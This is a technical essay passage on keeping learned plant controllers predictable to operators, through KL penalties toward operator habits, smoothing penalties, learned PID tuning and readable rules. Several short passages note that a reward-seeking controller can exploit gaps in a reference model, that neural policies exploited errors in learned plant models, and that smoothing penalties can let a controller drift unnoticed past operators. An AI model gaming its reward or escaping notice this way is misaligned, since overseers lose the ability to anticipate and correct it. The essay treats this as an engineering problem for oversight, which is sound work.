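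But the quadratic approximation works only near the optimum. In the simulated plant that Zhao and colleagues studied, raising the chilled-water temperature above about 8 °C drove the pump to full speed. The plant could then no longer hold its supply air temperature, and the fan also used more power. Two common reset rules, which raise the set point in some conditions, used slightly more energy than leaving it fixed, so staying close to these familiar rules would have kept a controller near behavior that was worse than making no adjustment.

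The efficiency lost by keeping to a habit also depends on the weather. Jaramillo, Braun and Horton (2014), in *Application of Near-Optimal Tower Control and Free Cooling*, simulated a plant at Purdue University whose tower fans held the condenser water at 23 °C all year, although its chillers could take water as cold as 13 °C. Choosing the best fan airflow for each load made the plant noticeably more efficient when the wet-bulb temperature was low, but the two strategies were about equally efficient when it approached 23 °C. A controller could therefore keep the water at the familiar 23 °C in humid summer weather with almost no loss of efficiency, and depart from that setting only in cooler weather.

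Tank timing and the number of running machines look more like the case with separate good regions. A single plant can contain all of these cases, so it is hard to justify using the same penalty weight for every move.

### Penalizing a change in probabilities

The compromises so far blend two moves into one between them. A KL penalty blends probabilities instead. For a single decision, the controller maximizes

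$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[r(a)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\beta$ sets how much reward each unit of divergence has to earn. The solution is

$$\pi_\beta(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

which is the reference policy with more weight on moves that earn more. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, a paper on training language-model agents, gives an identity that proves this. Taking logarithms of the solution gives $r(a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\beta(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective for any policy $\pi$ into

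$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi_\beta$.

If operators make a move a tenth as often as their usual one, its reward must be higher by $\beta \ln 10$, or about $2.3\beta$, for the controller to choose the two equally often. A move with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero however large its reward. A reference policy estimated from plant records therefore has to give some probability to moves that operators have never made, unless the engineers want to forbid them.

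With the KL penalty, the storage tank's controller would start filling at midnight on some days and at noon on others. It would avoid the six o'clock compromise because that hour is both unfamiliar and expensive. The mixed schedule is cheaper, but an operator couldn't tell which start time to expect on a given day.

The same objective limits how much reward the penalty can cost. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest reward when there is no penalty. Since $\pi_\beta$ maximizes the penalized objective, it must score at least as well on it as $\pi^*$ does, and rearranging that inequality gives

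$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r] \;\le\; \beta\,\big[D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - D_{KL}(\pi_\beta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big] \;\le\; \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

If the best policy always makes one particular move $a^*$, the last expression is $\beta \ln(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^*))$. The penalty can't lower the original reward much if operators already make the best move fairly often or if $\beta$ is small. When $\beta$ is large, the bound is weak, and *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) notes that the policy can then score far below the best one on the original reward.

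Each move a plant controller makes affects what comes later. Zhang shows that the solution has the same form when a move's reward is replaced by its long-run value, which includes future KL penalties. A controller may therefore avoid a high-reward move because it would lead to a situation where every good move is unfamiliar. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) gives the matching identity for a whole sequence of moves: a policy's shortfall on the penalized objective equals the penalty weight times its expected total divergence from the penalized optimum.

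The bound adds up over moves in the same way. If a controller makes 288 moves a day and operators make the best move at least 2% of the time in every situation, the penalty costs at most $288 \times 3.9\beta$ a day. If $\beta$ is one cent, that is about 11 dollars a day.

### A worked example with three moves

Suppose that in some state of the plant the operators choose among three moves with probabilities 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02, and that these moves are worth 0, 1 and 2, so that the best move is the one they make least often.

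| | Operators | Controller, $\beta = 1$ | Controller, $\beta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of move 1 (worth 0) | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| Probability of move 2 (worth 1) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Probability of move 3 (worth 2) | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Expected value | 0.22 | 0.55 | 1.84 |
| KL divergence from the operators (nats) | 0 | 0.18 | 3.10 |

A nat is the unit of divergence with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. With $\beta = 0.25$, the controller loses 0.16 compared with always making the best move. The tighter form of the bound limits this loss to 0.20, and the simpler form limits it to 0.98. With $\beta = 1$, the simpler bound is 3.9, which is useless here because no policy can lose more than 2.

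An operator who expects the usual move will be right 80% of the time with a colleague at the controls, 56% with the first controller and 1% with the second. The second controller earns over 90% of the maximum, but in this state it has almost nothing in common with the operators. The first is still fairly close to them, but it is the most random of the three, with an entropy of 1.34 bits compared with 0.82 for the operators.

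Engineers might prefer a controller that always makes its most probable move, since random choices are hard to defend in a control room. The gradual trade-off then becomes a series of jumps. When $\beta$ is above 0.67, the controller makes move 1, as the operators usually do, and gains nothing from its training. Between 0.67 and 0.46 it makes move 2, and below 0.46 it makes move 3. A small change in $\beta$ can therefore change behavior entirely in a few states while leaving it the same in most.

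### Rare surprises and limits for each state

Training usually applies the KL penalty to an average over the states the plant visits, so the penalty can be low even if a few moves are very surprising. Suppose a controller behaves exactly like the operators in 99% of states, but in the remaining 1% it always makes a move that operators make there one time in a thousand. The divergence in those states is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats, so the average is only about 0.07 nats. A controller would have the same average if, in every state, it chose between two moves that operators make equally often with probabilities of 68% and 32%, and hardly anyone would notice the difference.

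If the controller acts every five minutes, 1% of its moves averages about three a day. Those moves could instead be concentrated in about three and a half days a year, possibly the hottest of the summer, when operators are most likely to have to take over. The average penalty encourages this pattern when a few states offer very large savings, because the controller can use its whole allowance of unfamiliar behavior in those states.

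Limiting the divergence in each state separately would prevent it. With a limit of 0.07 nats per state, the controller could make the one-in-a-thousand move at most about 3% of the time in any state. If a controller always makes the same move in a given state, the divergence there is $\ln(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a))$, so a limit sets a minimum for how common that move has to be. A limit of 3 nats permits only moves that operators make at least 5% of the time. In the three-move example, this allows move 2 but not move 3, and the controller earns 1 instead of 2.

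Limiting how far a controller may depart from familiar behavior in each state reduces performance at least as much as setting the same numerical limit on the average, because the controller can't stay closer to familiar behavior in some states in order to depart further where it helps most. Whether the stricter limit is worthwhile depends on the state. The controller can probably forgo an unusual move that saves energy during normal operation, but a move that keeps a reactor within its temperature limits should not be ruled out just because operators rarely needed it. An engineer could set wider limits for such states, though someone would have to identify them beforehand.

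A per-state limit also depends on how good the reference policy is in that state. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, use a limit close to a per-state one. It bounds KL divergence in the worst case over everything the controller might observe, but adds up the divergence over a whole run of moves. They prove that even this limit can fail if the reference is an idealized statistical model of trusted people. In an unprecedented situation, such a model has too little data to rule out moves those people would never make, so it has to give those moves some probability, which a reward-seeking controller can exploit.

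A controller can be close to a model of the operators, and the model close to the operators, yet the controller may not be close to the operators themselves. Suppose operators never make a certain move but the model gives it a probability of 0.1%. A controller that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from it, and the operators' divergence from the model is tiny, but the controller's divergence from the operators is infinite.

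A plant's records provide little protection on the hottest day it has ever had, however strictly the controller is limited to familiar behavior. Cohen and colleagues propose a reference model that asks for help when it is uncertain. In a plant, the controller could go back to a known rule or ask the operator before acting. They couldn't test the proposal because the model requires too much computation to run without approximations that don't exist yet.

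## Simulation and hardware tests of penalties on abrupt moves

Engineers can add a penalty on abrupt moves to almost any controller because it requires only a record of the previous move, whereas keeping a controller close to its operators' habits requires a model of those habits. They usually add the penalty to protect the equipment, so most tests measure how much the control signal fluctuates rather than what an operator could predict.

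### Move suppression in MPC

For a single controlled variable $y$ with set point $y_s$, the MPC cost function with move suppression becomes

$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \big[(y_{t+k} - y_s)^2 + \rho\,(\Delta u_{t+k-1})^2\big]$$

Here $\rho$ sets how heavily moves count against errors over the next $N$ steps. In the simplest possible plant, a move of one unit changes $y$ by one unit one step later. If the present error is $e = y_s - y$ and the controller looks only one step ahead, it minimizes $(e - \Delta u)^2 + \rho\,\Delta u^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

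$$\Delta u = \frac{e}{1+\rho}$$

Each step therefore removes $1/(1+\rho)$ of the remaining error. At $\rho = 1$ the error halves every time and is below 5% of its original size after 5 steps. At $\rho = 4$ each step removes only a fifth, and reaching 5% takes 14 steps. For a controller that acts every five minutes, that is 25 minutes compared with 70. (A controller that plans far ahead is less gentle at the same $\rho$, taking 4 and 7 steps, because it counts what a lingering error will cost later.)

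At $\rho = 4$, each move the controller makes in this plant is 80% of the one before, so an operator who has seen one move can predict the rest. This regularity comes from the simple plant and the fixed formula as much as from the penalty, and a neural network trained with the same penalty may not show it.

MPC needs a penalty on abrupt moves, or a similar term, to run equipment smoothly. *Optimal Control of District Cooling Energy Plant with Reinforcement Learning and MPC* (2023) reports that a first MPC design that did nothing to limit switching turned chillers on and off extremely often.

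### Ways to smooth a learned controller

The most direct translation to reinforcement learning subtracts the penalty from the reward:

$$r'_t = r_t - \lambda\,\|a_t - a_{t-1}\|^2$$

The policy then needs the previous move $a_{t-1}$ as an input, because otherwise the same readings and action could earn different rewards with nothing in the inputs to account for the difference. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026), in *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also tried penalties on second and third differences. A second-order penalty penalizes changes in the pace of movement, so it is zero when a set point climbs at a steady rate.

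The shape of the penalty also determines whether one abrupt change is penalized more than several small ones. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model*, controlled fans with four modes, from off (0) to high (3), and used either a linear penalty, $|\Delta a|$, or a logarithmic one, $\log(1+|\Delta a|)$. Going from off to high adds up to a linear penalty of 3 whether the fan jumps there or passes through each mode. The logarithmic penalty is 1.39 for the jump and 2.08 for the three small steps combined, so it discourages the abrupt change less. A squared penalty discourages the abrupt change more, at 9 for the jump and 3 for the three steps combined.

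A reward penalty works only indirectly, since the algorithm has to learn from experience how its moves affect the reward. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, left the reward alone and changed the loss, the quantity that training minimizes when it adjusts the policy. Their method, CAPS, adds two terms:

$$\lambda_T\,\|\pi(s_t) - \pi(s_{t+1})\| + \lambda_S\,\|\pi(s_t) - \pi(\bar s_t)\|$$

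The first penalty is temporal and reduces the difference between successive moves. The second is spatial and compares the policy's move in the current state with its move in $\bar s_t$, a randomly chosen nearby state. This discourages large reactions to small differences in the readings.

Other methods limit how sharply the policy's moves can change with its input, across all inputs. They aim for a small Lipschitz constant $K$, which guarantees that two states a distance $d$ apart never lead to moves more than $Kd$ apart. Some build the limit into the network, which can slow down every decision, and others penalize the network's slope during training.

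A rate limit prevents moves above a certain size. It has to be in force during training, because a policy trained without it has learned from moves that took full effect. Filters also hold back a controller's output, and when Mysore and colleagues added them to a trained network, some caused overshoot and oscillation, and one caused a complete loss of control.

A policy can output the change in a set point instead of the set point itself. Capping the output then limits how far the set point can move in each step, but the policy needs the current set point as an input, and errors in its output add up. A bias of 0.05 °C in every five-minute step shifts the set point by 0.6 °C an hour. Random exploration also adds up, so early in training the set point wanders instead of jumping.

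### Results on robots

Mysore and colleagues tested CAPS on a real drone that had to follow a pilot's rotation commands. They compared it with a tuned PID controller and with Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller with a reward engineered for smoothness. To score smoothness, they split the control signal into frequencies, multiplied the strength of each by its frequency, and averaged the results, so fast oscillation counted most.

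| Controller in real flight | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Smoothness score × 1,000 (lower is smoother) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.2 | 22.9 | 4.30 |
| Temporal term only | 7.8 | 7.6 | 1.10 |
| Spatial term only | 14.9 | 4.6 | 0.37 |
| Both terms (CAPS) | 9.3 | 4.9 | 0.16 |

CAPS drew 79% less current than Neuroflight, but its tracking error was 79% larger. Mysore and colleagues considered this acceptable for flight. The spatial term seems to account for most of the lost accuracy.

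*Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that the spatial term is often unnecessary. When two states can lead to the same next state, the temporal term pulls the move made in each toward the move made in that next state, and so pulls the two moves toward each other. The paper proves that the expected squared difference between the moves in two such states is at most twice the temporal penalty. Its method, CATS, uses only the temporal term and raises its weight steadily from zero during training, so that the policy learns the task before it learns to do it smoothly.

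They tested CATS on five simulated tasks with two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC. The smoothness score fell by 63% on average. For the walking robot Ant, trained with SAC, the gradual increase made a large difference to the return (the total reward in a run):

| Temporal penalty | Return | Smoothness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,656 | 2.29 |
| Full weight throughout | 2,572 | 0.29 |
| Half weight throughout | 3,129 | 0.53 |
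| Rising from zero to full weight (CATS) | 4,251 | 0.56 |

The last two versions have the same average weight and are about equally smooth, but the one with the rising weight had a return over a third higher. The general claim that CATS preserves return needs some caution, though, because Ahn and colleagues chose its settings by taking the smoothest version whose return was within the statistical uncertainty of the unpenalized version's, if there was one. They tuned one competing method to the same extent and ran the other four with settings from an earlier study.

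*Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) presents ASAP, a method that trains a predictor to guess the policy's next move from the state before it and penalizes the policy for departing from that guess. It also penalizes second differences. Of these methods, ASAP comes closest to rewarding foreseeable moves, but its predictor is part of the policy's network and has all of the policy's inputs, while an operator does not.

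With PPO on six simulated tasks, ASAP lowered the smoothness score, where lower means smoother, by 43% on average. The largest reduction was 90%, on the one-legged robot Hopper, whose return fell from 2,902 to 2,691. Kwak and Hwang suggest that the method smoothed too much when rapid changes were needed. When Ahn and colleagues ran ASAP on Hopper with a differently tuned PPO, the score fell by 62% and the return rose slightly. On a lunar landing task, by contrast, ASAP raised the return in the first study and lowered it in the second. The effect of smoothing on return evidently depends on how well the engineers tuned the controller beforehand.

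*Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (Kobayashi and Yamanaka, 2026) revises L2C2, an older spatial penalty that had barely smoothed control. In plants or robots with many measurements, L2C2's weight was nearly always close to the minimum. Its measure of the difference between two policies also leveled off when that difference was large, so the penalty stopped driving training toward smoother control where it was most needed. L2C2 also averaged over all states equally, while the new version concentrates on the worst ones. The redesigned penalty gave smoother control in all six combinations of three tasks and two algorithms, and higher returns in five. But on Ant, where the goal is speed, performance fell as smoothing increased.

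Two of these methods also ran on real machines. Ahn and colleagues had a robot arm reach for 36 targets and stay within 10 cm of each for a second. It succeeded 8% of the time with plain PPO, 50% with CAPS and 72% with CATS. Plain PPO failed mainly because the arm kept oscillating around the target. Kobayashi and Yamanaka's four-legged robot used less energy with their penalty and followed commands about as accurately as without it.

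In Ahmed and colleagues' study of higher-order penalties, the third-order penalty cut the return by about 30% on both HalfCheetah and Hopper, although the Hopper results varied so much between runs that the true loss is uncertain. They conclude that penalizing third differences works best, but they gave all three penalties the same weight. For a signal that alternates between +1 and −1, the squared first difference is 4 and the squared third difference is 64. The third-order penalty was therefore up to 16 times as strong against rapid switching as the first-order one, and a heavier first-order penalty might have worked as well.

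### Results on buildings and processes

Most of this evidence comes from robots, which act many times a second, but the basic problem may also affect slower controllers. Mysore and colleagues found that networks learn jittery behavior more readily when they act much faster than the system can respond. This is the case for a controller that changes a set point every five minutes in a building that takes hours to warm up.

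Studies of plant control often include a smoothing term without making it the focus of the experiment. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) penalizes large steps in the inputs of a simulated polymerization reactor, and *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) discourages frequent chiller switching. A smoothing term is not always necessary. In *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a controller for a stirred-tank reactor was smoother than its baseline even though its reward penalized the size of the valve opening rather than changes in it.

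Yang and colleagues tested their controller on a simulated seven-room office with a fan in each room. It used 138 kWh, compared with 149 kWh for the rival that used the least energy, and people were more comfortable. In their abstract, they claim 47% less fluctuation than the best methods, but their table of results shows an 18% reduction against the smoothest rival. The new controller also predicted temperatures and occupancy differently from its rivals, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the penalty.

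Ahmed and colleagues report that smoothing reduced equipment switching by 60% in a simulated two-zone building. They do not report how this affected energy use, and rely instead on earlier studies of the energy wasted by frequent starts.

In *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle*, the same team (Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey, 2026) simulated a heat pump and charged the controller 0.0133 euros for every compressor start, the price of a new compressor divided by the number of starts it should survive. During two weeks of peak heating, the built-in controller started the compressor about once a day. A controller trained with PPO started it 4.3 times a day, and one trained with SAC on the same reward kept it running continuously. The SAC controller's running costs were 11.5% higher than the built-in controller's in the peak period and 53% higher in a milder one, partly because it kept the house more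 comfortable.

However, the SAC controller's output was not especially smooth. In the peak period, its commands changed about twice as much from one step to the next as the built-in controller's did. Training penalized compressor starts but not these fluctuations, and it removed only the starts. The simulation also counted the compressor as running at a thousandth of its capacity, while a real one would have to stop well above that level.

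### Smooth but surprising, familiar but abrupt

A controller can have an excellent smoothness score and still do things that no operator expects, because the score depends only on frequency and amplitude. Suppose one controller swings a set point by 2 °C either way over a day, and another makes it flutter by 0.1 °C every twenty minutes. The flutter adds 3.6 times as much to the score, though an operator would probably worry more about the daily swing.

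Move penalties can encourage slow drift. With a squared penalty, a change spread evenly over $n$ steps incurs only $1/n$ of the penalty for the same change made at once. A controller that lowers the chilled water from 7.75 °C to 5.6 °C in steps of 0.05 °C takes 43 steps, or about three and a half hours, and incurs one forty-third of the penalty for a single drop. No single step would catch an operator's attention, so one who last looked at the screen in the morning finds the plant in an unfamiliar state at lunchtime. A sudden drop would at least have been noticeable. The autopilot that compensates for ice without any visible sign presents a similar problem.

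Small moves make the next value easy to predict. If a controller never moves a set point by more than 0.1 °C per step, an operator who guesses that nothing will change is always within 0.1 °C of the next value. But after two hours of five-minute steps, the set point could have moved as much as 2.4 °C in either direction. Like an entropy penalty, a smoothness penalty doesn't take into account which direction operators expect.

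Spatial smoothness seems more likely to help operators. A policy with a small Lipschitz constant responds similarly to similar conditions, so an operator could predict its behavior by remembering what it did on a similar day. For example, if its set point can change by at most 0.5 °C for each degree of wet-bulb temperature, a day that is two degrees warmer but otherwise identical will bring a set point within 1 °C of the remembered one. But two days that look alike to an operator may differ in many of the 50 measurements that a controller receives. None of these studies tested the idea on people.

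The guarantee also does not cover starting and stopping machines. The Brisbane controller's rule for starting its second chiller is abrupt, since a difference of a few kilowatts in load determines whether one large machine runs or two, but operators already know the rule.

Penalizing starts could make a chiller controller harder to predict, even though it would switch less often. Suppose that running an unneeded chiller wastes 10 dollars an hour and that the reward subtracts 30 dollars for each start. The controller will then keep the chiller on through any dip in load that it expects to last less than three hours, and turn it off for longer ones. An operator who can see the present load but not the controller's forecast would predict some of these decisions wrongly.

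### When smoothing delays a needed response

In the one-step plant, suppose that a rising load pushes the temperature another 0.1 °C off its set point at every step. With move suppression, the error settles at $0.1 \times (1+\rho)$ and stays there while the load keeps rising. This error is 0.2 °C at $\rho = 1$ and 0.5 °C at $\rho = 4$. Both are harmless if the nearest limit is 2 °C from the set point, but the 0.5 °C error exceeds a limit 0.3 °C away. Smoothing is therefore most likely to cause trouble when disturbances grow quickly relative to how fast the controller corrects errors.

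A penalty still lets the controller make a large move when the reward is high enough, but a hard rate limit does not. With a limit of 0.1 °C per five minutes, going from 7.75 °C to 5.6 °C takes 110 minutes, however urgent the need. Engineers could relax the limit when the plant approaches a constraint, but the controller would then make its largest moves in conditions that operators rarely see, just when they might have to take over.

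However, smoother control does not always make a robot slower to cope, because rapid corrections can upset its balance. When Kobayashi and Yamanaka doubled the commanded sideways speed of their four-legged robot and removed the pauses between commands, it fell over with the ordinary policy but kept walking with the smoothed one.

A controller with a good forecast can also avoid the delay by starting early. In the simulated office, the controller that Yang and colleagues trained began cooling rooms before anyone arrived. Operators would soon get used to that on weekday mornings. But the controller also increased cooling shortly before people got up from their desks at around half past twelve, and an operator who saw everyone still seated would have no obvious reason to expect the increase.

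## Learned controllers restricted to forms that operators already know

A controller trained with a penalty on abrupt moves is usually still a neural network, so an operator can't work out its next move from the readings. Engineers can instead pick a form that operators already know, such as a PID loop or a short list of if-then rules, and let training settle only the details. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of policies with that form and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, training looks for

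$$\max_{\pi \in \mathcal{F}} J(\pi)$$

Restricting the controller to $\mathcal{F}$ can improve performance in practice, because training rarely finds the best unrestricted policy and a smaller set is easier to search. If training always found the best policy available, the restriction could never help, since the best policy in $\mathcal{F}$ can't outperform the best unrestricted one.

### Learned tuning of PID loops

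A PID controller calculates its output from the error $e$, the set point minus the measurement. The change in output at each time step is

$$\Delta u_t = K_p\,(e_t - e_{t-1}) + K_i\, e_t\, \Delta t + K_d\,\frac{e_t - 2e_{t-1} + e_{t-2}}{\Delta t}$$

The three terms are proportional to the error, its sum over time (the integral) and its rate of change (the derivative). Tuning means choosing the gains, which are the constants $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$.

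Suppose the controller for a heating valve has $K_p = 5$, $K_i = 1$ and $K_d = 0$, with valve position in percent and time in minutes. If the water is 1.0 °C below its set point and a minute later 1.2 °C below, the valve opens by $5 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 1.2 = 2.2$ percentage points. An operator could calculate this on paper, and one who has watched the loop for years would expect roughly that much without doing so.

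Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem*, point out that a PID formula is a very small neural network with the gains as its weights. Reinforcement learning can therefore adjust the gains directly. A larger network, needed only for training, estimates the long-run reward of each move, and training shifts the gains in the direction that raises the estimate. Engineers can start from the gains the plant already uses.

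The same University of British Columbia group then worked with Honeywell to train a controller on a real pair of water tanks (Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues, 2021, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Shallow Controllers*). The controller had to hold the water level in the upper tank and was penalized by $|e| + 0.1\,\Delta u^2$ at each step. It trained without a simulator or past data. With the starting gains, the level either overshot by about 40% or took about three and a half minutes to settle. Performance leveled off after about ten set-point changes, or 40 minutes.

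Over three such experiments, the accumulated error averaged 18% less than with SIMC, a standard set of tuning rules, and 27% less than with Honeywell's own automatic tuner, though that tuner needs only about ten minutes. If tracking became too poor during training, the system switched to gains known to be stable. *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a similar fallback to baseline gains.

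Another approach is to find a good policy in a less readable form and then convert it into one operators already know. Jesawada, Yerudkar and colleagues (2022) did this in *A Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Approach for PID Design*, producing one fixed set of PID gains for a simulated cart that balances a pole.

### Familiar structures with learned parts

Fixed PID gains work best near one operating point. In *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024), Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues let a neural network choose new gains at every step, while the PID formula still calculates the control move from the error. They trained it on a simulated reactor with two loops. One adjusts the coolant temperature to control product concentration, and the other adjusts the inlet flow to control volume. *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process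 Control* (2026) applies a related approach to batch processes.

An operator can predict less with this design. If the heating valve's gains could vary between half and twice their usual values, the same readings could open the valve by anywhere from 1.1 to 4.4 points, though the operator would still know the direction. But in the simulated reactor, the proportional gain of the concentration loop could range from −5 to 25, so even the direction of a move depended on the network.

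Lawrence and colleagues advised against changing gains at every step when engineers can avoid it. Switching makes the stability of the whole system harder to analyze, even if each set of gains is stable by itself.

Restricting a controller's form doesn't necessarily make it familiar or readable. *A modular framework for stabilizing deep reinforcement learning control* (Loewen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes training a neural network within a mathematical framework that generates all the controllers that stabilize a given plant. The plant stays stable during and after training, which operators would surely welcome, but they still couldn't calculate the controller's next move.

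### Short formulas found by genetic programming

In *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017) of Siemens and the Technical University of Munich designed a method for the supervisory layer above the PID loops, with wind and gas turbines as typical cases. It searches for a short formula:

1. Train neural networks on recorded data to predict how the plant responds to each move.
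2. Generate up to 1,000 random formulas from measurements, constants, arithmetic and a few functions such as "if".
3. Let each formula control the simulated plant and add up its rewards.
4. Keep the better formulas, swap parts between them, adjust their constants and add some new random ones.
5. Repeat for 1,000 generations, and list the best formula at each level of complexity.

Complexity is a weighted count of a formula's parts. A measurement, a constant or a multiplication counts as 1, a division as 2 and an "if" as 5. Engineers can change these weights to match what their experts find readable.

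The chilled-water policy from the Brisbane simulations could be approximated by a formula of this kind. If $x$ is the load on a scale from 0 (lightest) to 1 (heaviest), and we assume a straight line between the two ends, the set point in °C is

$$T = 7.75 - 2.15\,x$$

This has a complexity of 5. When the load rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the set point falls from about 6.7 to 6.1 °C, so an operator can read both the direction and the size of the change from one line.

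In one test by Hein and colleagues, an underpowered car had to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A formula with a complexity of 1 was enough, which was to push in the direction the car is already moving. Their industrial benchmark, a simulation with delayed effects and random noise, needed more complex policies. The ones they print consist of three formulas each and have complexities of 21 to 29. Some inputs are readings from two to four steps earlier, and each input has to be rescaled by its average and standard deviation. An operator would be unlikely to work out such a policy during a shift, though an engineer could check it at a desk.

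### Small decision trees

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the readings that ends in a move. To get one from a neural policy, engineers run the policy in a simulator, record the move it makes in each state, and fit a tree to the record. At each branch, the fitting algorithm picks the question that best separates the moves. A tree with three levels of questions has at most eight outcomes.

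A small tree can't copy the network exactly, and its mistakes lead to states that the record of the network's behavior doesn't cover. A common remedy is to let the tree control the simulated plant, record what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches, add these examples and fit the tree again.

For the storage tank under the Brisbane tariff, a tree might come out like this:

- Is it between four and nine in the evening? If so, draw on the tank until it is empty.
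- If not, does power cost less than 0.10 dollars per kilowatt-hour, and is there room in the tank? If both, fill it.
- Otherwise, leave the tank alone.

Suppose the tank is 30% full at one o'clock and fills by 20 percentage points an hour. The operator can see that it will keep filling until four, when the price rises, and will then be 90% full. If a pump trips at half past two, the operator takes over with the tank 60% full, knowing that the plant was going to depend on it from four.

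Copying a neural policy into a small form can fail badly, though. Hein and colleagues also used genetic programming to find formulas that imitate a trained network's moves, rather than formulas that earn high reward. The imitations did almost as well as the formulas trained directly on reward on the hill-climbing car, clearly worse on a balancing task, and very poorly on the industrial benchmark. They were fitted only to states from the network's own runs, without the remedy described above, so trees that use it may do better. But a formula that closely matches the network's moves won't necessarily perform as well.

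### Performance compared with neural policies

Bloor and colleagues compared their design with an ordinary PID controller and with a neural network that sets the coolant temperature and inlet flow directly. The table gives the total penalty in each test, so lower is better.

| Test on the simulated reactor | Fixed PID | Network that sets PID gains | Neural network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| New set points, one outside the training range | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.08 |
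| Unmeasured change in the feed | – | 1.38 | 1.76 |
| Set point near the maximum concentration | 6.81 | 4.04 | – |

In the set-point test, even the fixed PID controller did better than the unrestricted network. That network may have been at a disadvantage because it had over 32,000 weights, compared with about a thousand for the network that set the PID gains, and the training method, which searches by moving 15 candidate policies around, suits small networks. The two networks reached similar rewards on the training set points. The PID structure evidently helped in new conditions, but a better-trained unrestricted network might have closed the gap. Bloor and colleagues call the gain-setting network's advantage over fixed PID marginal in normal operation.

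In the genetic programming study, the neural policies did slightly better than the formulas on the learned plant models used for training, where the formulas' median penalty was about 2% higher on the hill-climbing task and 1.5% higher on the balancing task. When Hein and colleagues tested the policies on the actual benchmarks, formulas with a complexity of 11 or more did better than the neural policy on both the balancing task and the industrial benchmark. By the same measure, the neural policy for the industrial benchmark had a complexity of 43,617. They conclude that the neural policies had exploited errors in the learned models, and that the formulas were too simple to do the same.

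A plant that trains its controller on a model fitted to historian data faces the same risk, so it may lose little or no performance by using a simple form. The case for a simple form is weaker where engineers have an accurate simulator and enough time to train a large network. The water-tank experiments don't show how much performance a simple form loses, because they compared learned PID gains only with other ways of tuning a PID controller. In the Brisbane storage simulations, the savings from the better hand-written rule fell between those of the two neural controllers.

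### Readable rules and foreseeable plants

A plant can be hard to anticipate even if every rule is readable, because the rules affect each other. Suppose the second chiller starts when the load passes 760 kW and stops when it drops below 680 kW. The buildings draw 600 kW, and filling the tank raises the load to 850 kW, so the second chiller starts and the chilled-water set point falls. When the tank is full, the load drops back to 600 kW and the chiller stops. To foresee this, an operator has to connect three rules that look unrelated. If the buildings draw 700 kW instead, the second chiller keeps running after the tank is full, although the same load would not have started it on a day without filling. A plant with 12 set points has 66 pairs that could interact.

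Simple forms do limit how surprising a move can be. The chilled-water formula keeps the set point between 5.6 and 7.75 °C and never raises it as the load grows. The tree never fills the tank at six in the evening. The second chiller may start at a minute the operator didn't expect, but it won't start at 300 kW. A neural policy comes with no such guarantee unless engineers add separate limits. This seems a good argument for fixed rules, but a weaker one for a PID loop whose gains a network can change freely.

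This predictability also covers only the controller's moves, and the plant's response can still surprise an operator. When Bloor and colleagues asked for a concentration near the maximum, the fixed PID controller became unstable. Warming the coolant yields more of the product up to about 390 K, but beyond that it increasingly speeds up a second reaction that consumes the product. Above that temperature, a controller with a positive gain still responds to a low concentration by adding heat, which lowers the concentration further. An operator could have calculated each move without foreseeing this result. The network that set the gains failed in the same way until its training included this region. It then lowered the gain, and its penalty fell to 2.07.

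The water tanks provide a milder example. Lawrence and colleagues trained two PID controllers from the same starting gains, penalizing absolute error in one and squared error in the other. In tests where the system changed, the water level overshot by an average of 7% with the first controller and 48% with the second. Both controllers had the same readable form and differed only in a few numbers, which mean little to anyone who hasn't watched the loop respond.

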